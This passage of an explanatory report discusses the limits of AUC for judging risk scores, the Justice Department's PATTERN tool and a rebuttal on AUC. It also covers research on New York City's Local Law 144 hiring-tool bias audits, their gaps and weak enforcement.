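Five pluses and five minuses make 25 pairs of a plus with a minus. C ranks the plus higher in 22 of them, for an AUC of 0.88, and D in 21, for an AUC of 0.84. D's only serious mistake is the minus in ninth place, which outranks four pluses. A threshold between the fourth and fifth people misclassifies only that person. C's mistakes are smaller but spread over more people, so every threshold leaves at least two errors. D is therefore more accurate at its best threshold, even though C has the higher AUC.

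This also limits what we can conclude from the audit's AUC figures, because a fall of 0.002 could hide a larger change in performance at a score of 18. The auditors showed that juvenile probation records aren't needed for a good AUC, but not that the records are useless at the threshold where the county acts.

### The price of an error

C reaches 80% accuracy at three different thresholds. The lowest produces two false alarms and no missed cases, the middle one produces one of each, and the highest produces two missed cases and no false alarms. Choosing between them means deciding which error is worse. The total cost of a tool's errors at a given threshold is:

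cost = (cost of a missed case × number of positives × share of positives missed) + (cost of a false alarm × number of negatives × share of negatives flagged)

"Positives" are people who have the outcome. Suppose a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm. C's errors then add up to 2 units of harm at the lowest threshold, 4 at the middle one and 6 at the highest. If a false alarm is instead three times as bad as a missed case, the order of the thresholds reverses.

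The choice of classifier can change too. D's best threshold gives one false alarm. C can avoid false alarms, but then it misses two cases, so it is better than D only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a missed case.

Any threshold implies a view about how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary investigation, even if nobody states it. Suppose an agency investigates whenever the chance of serious harm is at least 20%, and the estimates are reliable. At exactly 20%, four out of five investigations would be false alarms, so the rule makes sense only if missing one case is about as bad as four unnecessary investigations. A parent, a caseworker and a county official might reasonably disagree about that ratio, and AUC can't show who is right because it averages over every threshold.

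### PATTERN in federal prisons

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' main applied example is PATTERN, which the Justice Department used in 2023 to estimate whether people leaving federal prison would be rearrested or returned to custody. It sorts prisoners into four risk levels, from minimum to high. The level affects which resources they can get and whether they can use credits from prison programmes towards earlier release.

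The department's 2019 report called PATTERN "15% more predictive" than other criminal justice tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the average for those tools. Comparing AUCs can't support that claim, especially when the tools were tested on different people. A 2020 report called PATTERN racially neutral because its AUC was nearly equal across racial groups, but similar AUCs don't show neutrality. If the tool added the same number of points to every Black prisoner's score, the ranking among Black prisoners would stay the same, and so would their AUC, but more of them would cross the threshold for "high risk".

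The department has changed PATTERN's thresholds several times. It adjusted those for version 1.3 partly to reduce racial disparities, which supports the paper's claim that setting a threshold is a policy choice. The department has also acknowledged that AUC is a poor guide to how accurate the "high risk" label is. Of the men in the training data whom version 1.3's violent reoffending scale would have labelled high risk, 35% were rearrested or returned to custody.

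The paper's estimate that the violence scale has an average error rate of about 7.5% is doubtful. It is based on the scale's AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 and the roughly 15% of the sample who had a rearrest for suspected violence. The paper notes that a tool with that error rate could still miss half of the violent cases. But the calculation assumes that all misclassifications are equally likely. If the scores of people with and without such a rearrest instead follow bell curves of equal width, a common textbook assumption, the lowest possible error rate is about 14%, only slightly better than the 15% from labelling nobody violent.

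### The rebuttal

In 2024, Baker, Bosch and colleagues replied in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*. They agree that people often misuse AUC but deny that the measure is to blame. They disclose that they work on predictive tools in education, and that two of them helped develop widely used models of high-school dropout.

Their best objection is to judging AUC by accuracy. Accuracy can look excellent when an outcome is rare. The tool that labelled nobody violent would be 85% accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5. Accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, the assumption that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues criticise. The example of C and D still proves that a model with a higher AUC can do worse at a particular threshold, but not that accuracy is the better measure.

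Baker and colleagues are also mostly right about rare outcomes, which make an AUC estimate less certain but distort accuracy more. However, the rebuttal is wrong that accuracy has no simple formula for a confidence interval. Accuracy is a proportion, so standard formulas apply. For a tool that is 80% accurate on 500 people, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also criticise a report on at-risk students for treating AUC as accuracy. Baker and colleagues reply that the report used "accuracy" in its everyday sense and explained this in a footnote. The wording was therefore not a technical mistake, but a school official could still misread the claim.

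Baker and colleagues add that several of the criticisms apply to any single measure. Accuracy can't establish that a tool is racially neutral either. A different measure also wouldn't have fixed Wisconsin's dropout warning system, which predicted individual outcomes well but had no effect on graduation rates. Baker and colleagues are right that this is no reason to single out AUC, but their point doesn't support the Justice Department's use of similar AUCs as proof that PATTERN is neutral.

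Finally, Baker and colleagues argue that developers need a single number to choose between models, and that AUC is useful when a threshold may change later, as PATTERN's did. When only some thresholds are realistic, developers can use a partial AUC, which covers just that range. Baker and colleagues overstate the 2023 paper's position when they read it as calling for an end to AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues write that using AUC is "not inherently bad" and ask developers to choose measures that suit the task. Both sides recommend looking at more than AUC, and Baker and colleagues accept that it gives thresholds that no agency would use the same weight as those that matter. Their arguments therefore don't refute the 2023 paper's central claim that a good AUC can't justify the threshold at which an agency acts.

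## Auditing New York City's hiring-tool audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, a month after Gerchick published her papers on risk scores. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the law made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It was therefore an early test of mandatory audits by independent outsiders, which Gerchick had asked the Federal Trade Commission for.

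### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council that employers and employment agencies may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants that they use the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for another form of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

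The audit centres on each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of the group's applicants whom the tool advances. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 study of the law by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

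Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the women's ratio barely passes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". Passing or failing it doesn't settle whether there was illegal discrimination.

Local Law 144 doesn't adopt even this rule of thumb. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. Other discrimination laws would still apply, but a separate agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own. The audits cover only race, ethnicity and sex, leaving out disability, age and pregnancy. Gerchick and her co-authors cite earlier research that attributes this narrow scope partly to industry lobbying.

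### Finding the audits

Gerchick's co-authors were Ro Encarnación and Danaé Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania, Cole Tanigawa-Lau of Stanford, Lena Armstrong of Harvard, and Ana Gutiérrez of the ACLU. The team tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024.

Finding the audits took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public list. The team searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, and then the websites of auditing firms, where one audit often led to several more. In late 2023, some team members put a tracker of their findings online.

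Some audits also disappeared when employers and auditors posted new ones at the same web address, overwriting the old ones. The team began saving permanent copies with the archiving service Perma.cc, but one report vanished before they had properly preserved it, so they had to leave it out.

The team ended up with 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The team could find audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law's scope, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law. The law requires a new audit every year, but the team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, which is better evidence of patchy compliance.

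The reports came as PDFs, slides and web pages, so the researchers copied some tables by hand and checked every entry against the original. Some selection rates didn't match the counts printed beside them, and the researchers recorded these figures as published. They also kept an informal "auditing hall of shame" for the worst work. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date in 86% of the audits.

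### What the audits reported

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Of the individual breakdowns of applicants, such as by sex or by race, 23% had a ratio that low. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

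The 53% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one audit can contain 23 ratios and some of the groups are tiny. The ratios cover two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of these. If a group has ten applicants and the top selection rate is 0.5, selecting one more or one fewer of them changes the group's ratio by 0.2. The law lets auditors omit the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but not all auditors do.

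The high ratios are also hard to trust because of the data behind them. Most reports (75%) used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. The team couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some auditors produced their test data by giving imaginary applicants random scores, which tend to produce similar results for all groups, whatever the tool does to real people. In the test data for one of HackerRank's tools, every group had the same selection rate.

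Real records pose a different problem because auditors may pool them across employers and jobs. Suppose one employer's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another's advances 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.6, but in the pooled data 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, so the ratio is 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

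Readers of an audit usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in different companies' reports and called them "silent duplicates". They think the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, probably drew partly on the same analyses. There could be an innocent explanation, such as pooling data from several employers, but readers can't confirm this from the reports.

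Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose the threshold. For these tools, the law replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group who score above the median of the whole sample. Few employers would advance exactly half of their applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published audit would show an impact ratio of 1. It would still show 1 if the employer interviewed only the top 20 people and 15 of them were men, although the women's ratio at that threshold would be 0.05/0.15, or 0.33.

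Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

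In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. The law requires auditors to report the number of these applicants but excludes them from the ratios.

The team worked out how far these people could change the results. Take one group, and suppose that every applicant with missing data belongs to it. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it advanced all of them:

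selected / (known + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (known + missing)

"Known" is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, and "selected" is how many of them advanced. Dividing both ends of the range by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose a group has 100 known applicants, of whom 40 advanced, and the top selection rate is 0.5. The reported impact ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants have missing data, the group's selection rate could be as low as 40/150 = 0.27 or as high as 90/150 = 0.6. The impact ratio is therefore between 0.53 and 1.2. (At 1.2, this group would be the most selected one, so under the law's definition its ratio would become 1 and the former leader's would drop to 0.83.)

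Of the ratios for which the team could calculate bounds, 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. The method makes this likely for small groups. The lower bound is the reported ratio multiplied by known/(known + missing), so even a reported ratio of 1 has a lower bound below 0.8 if the missing applicants exceed a quarter of the group's known members. For a group with 20 known members, six missing applicants are enough, even if the audit covers thousands of people.

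The team also tried the milder assumption that applicants with missing data are divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. The multiplier is then the share of *all* applicants whose group is known, so a ratio of 1 falls below 0.8 only if more than a fifth of all applicants have missing data. Under this assumption, 28% of the lower bounds were below 0.8.

The bounds show only that many of the published ratios aren't enough to determine whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule. Neither percentage estimates how many tools break it. The missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once, and the researchers say they are unlikely to all belong to one. The milder version still assumes that the tool rejected every missing applicant in the group, and both percentages include published ratios that were already below 0.8. The milder version isn't a safe estimate either,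 because people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from those who do.

Employers could often narrow the range, since they can check whether the tool advanced the applicants with missing data. If it advanced 20 of the 50 in the example, the group's rate is lowest when the group includes all 30 rejected applicants and none of the 20 who advanced, which gives 40/130. The rate is highest in the reverse case, which gives 60/120. The impact ratio must then be between 0.62 and 1. The law doesn't require this calculation, and the team recommends that future laws require it.

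### Ten recommendations

That is one of ten recommendations for future audit laws. Most of them answer a specific difficulty that the team had met.

| Fault | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Audits are hard to find, compare and preserve | Employers file audits with the enforcing agency, which publishes them in one place. They keep old audits online. They use a standard format that software can read, with the tool's version and date of first use. |
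| Results don't reflect how employers use the tool | Auditors explain how they pooled the data, and measure disparities across the whole range of scores. They get more access to the system itself. |
| Some people and groups are left out | Auditors analyse applicants with missing data and publish bounds. They also cover characteristics such as disability, pregnancy and age. |
| Companies draw their own conclusions | Auditors reach a verdict under clear, published guidelines. |
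| Results have no consequences | Employers disclose who reviewed the audit and how they act on bias. They register a compliant audit before using a tool, and the agency visibly penalises those who don't. |

Under the proposal on pooling, the law could require auditors to describe the audit data and the thresholds that employers set in an attached datasheet or model card, the type of document Gerchick had worked on at Hugging Face. An independent auditor, rather than the developer, would then have a legal duty to write the card. The incentive to hide poor results would remain, because employers choose their auditors and could look for a lenient one. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say that even all ten recommendations together would probably not be enough.

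### Who has to publish an audit

Wright and colleagues had studied the law in its first months from an applicant's point of view. They had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The study's main point is that outsiders can't know whether the other employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its output more weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

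Employers' discretion may also make the published results look better than audit results overall. An employer with a bad audit might reasonably risk a fine rather than publish the results, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers calculate as at most $547,500 a year.

Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the published impact ratios were above 0.8, while the later study found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because the first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 23 ratios would have a 61% chance of containing at least one that low.

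Some writers defend the law with reservations. Wright and colleagues credit it with creating a market for auditors and making more information public, and few of the 116 audits would exist without it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, call it landmark legislation and expect better enforcement to give employers clearer expectations. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and carried out every audit in which Gerchick's team found silent duplicates. Better enforcement would help with missing and sloppy audits, but not with the use of the median or pooled data, since the law permits both.

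### Enforcement

When Gerchick and her co-authors published, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, released a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

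The department had relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two about hiring tools. So few complaints are poor evidence that employers were following the law. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even if the hotline worked, applicants would have little way of knowing that a tool had rejected them or that the law covered the tool.

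The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU, so the city was relying on outside researchers to learn which companies had published audits.

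Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check that employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises because an employer that publishes nothing is the least likely to attract a complaint.

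The city has since done more about AI, though not specifically about this law. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, and leaves Local Law 144 unchanged. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal.

The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* told companies to list their automated hiring tools and to expect tougher investigations from a department with more money and staff. It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone under Local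 Law 144.

The four-fifths rule tests for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice excludes one group more than another. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact. Burrows argues that this protection is one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable when automated systems discriminate. If federal agencies stop pursuing disparate-impact cases, an employer that publishes a low ratio in a New York audit will face less risk.

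### Gerchick's position on regulation

In November 2023, four months after the law took effect, Gerchick and Akselrod published standards for a meaningful audit, only some of which the law meets. It requires an independent auditor and separate results for combinations of race and sex, but it allows test data, which does not have to reflect how people use a tool.

The law also does not require employers to withdraw a biased tool, a requirement Gerchick had urged in 2022. In January 2026, she made the point that an AI system's risk depends on where an institution uses it. This also helps explain her objection to pooled audits, because the same résumé scorer can be fairly harmless at one employer and exclude people at another that sets a higher threshold. Gerchick does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend,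 or on catastrophic risks from AI.
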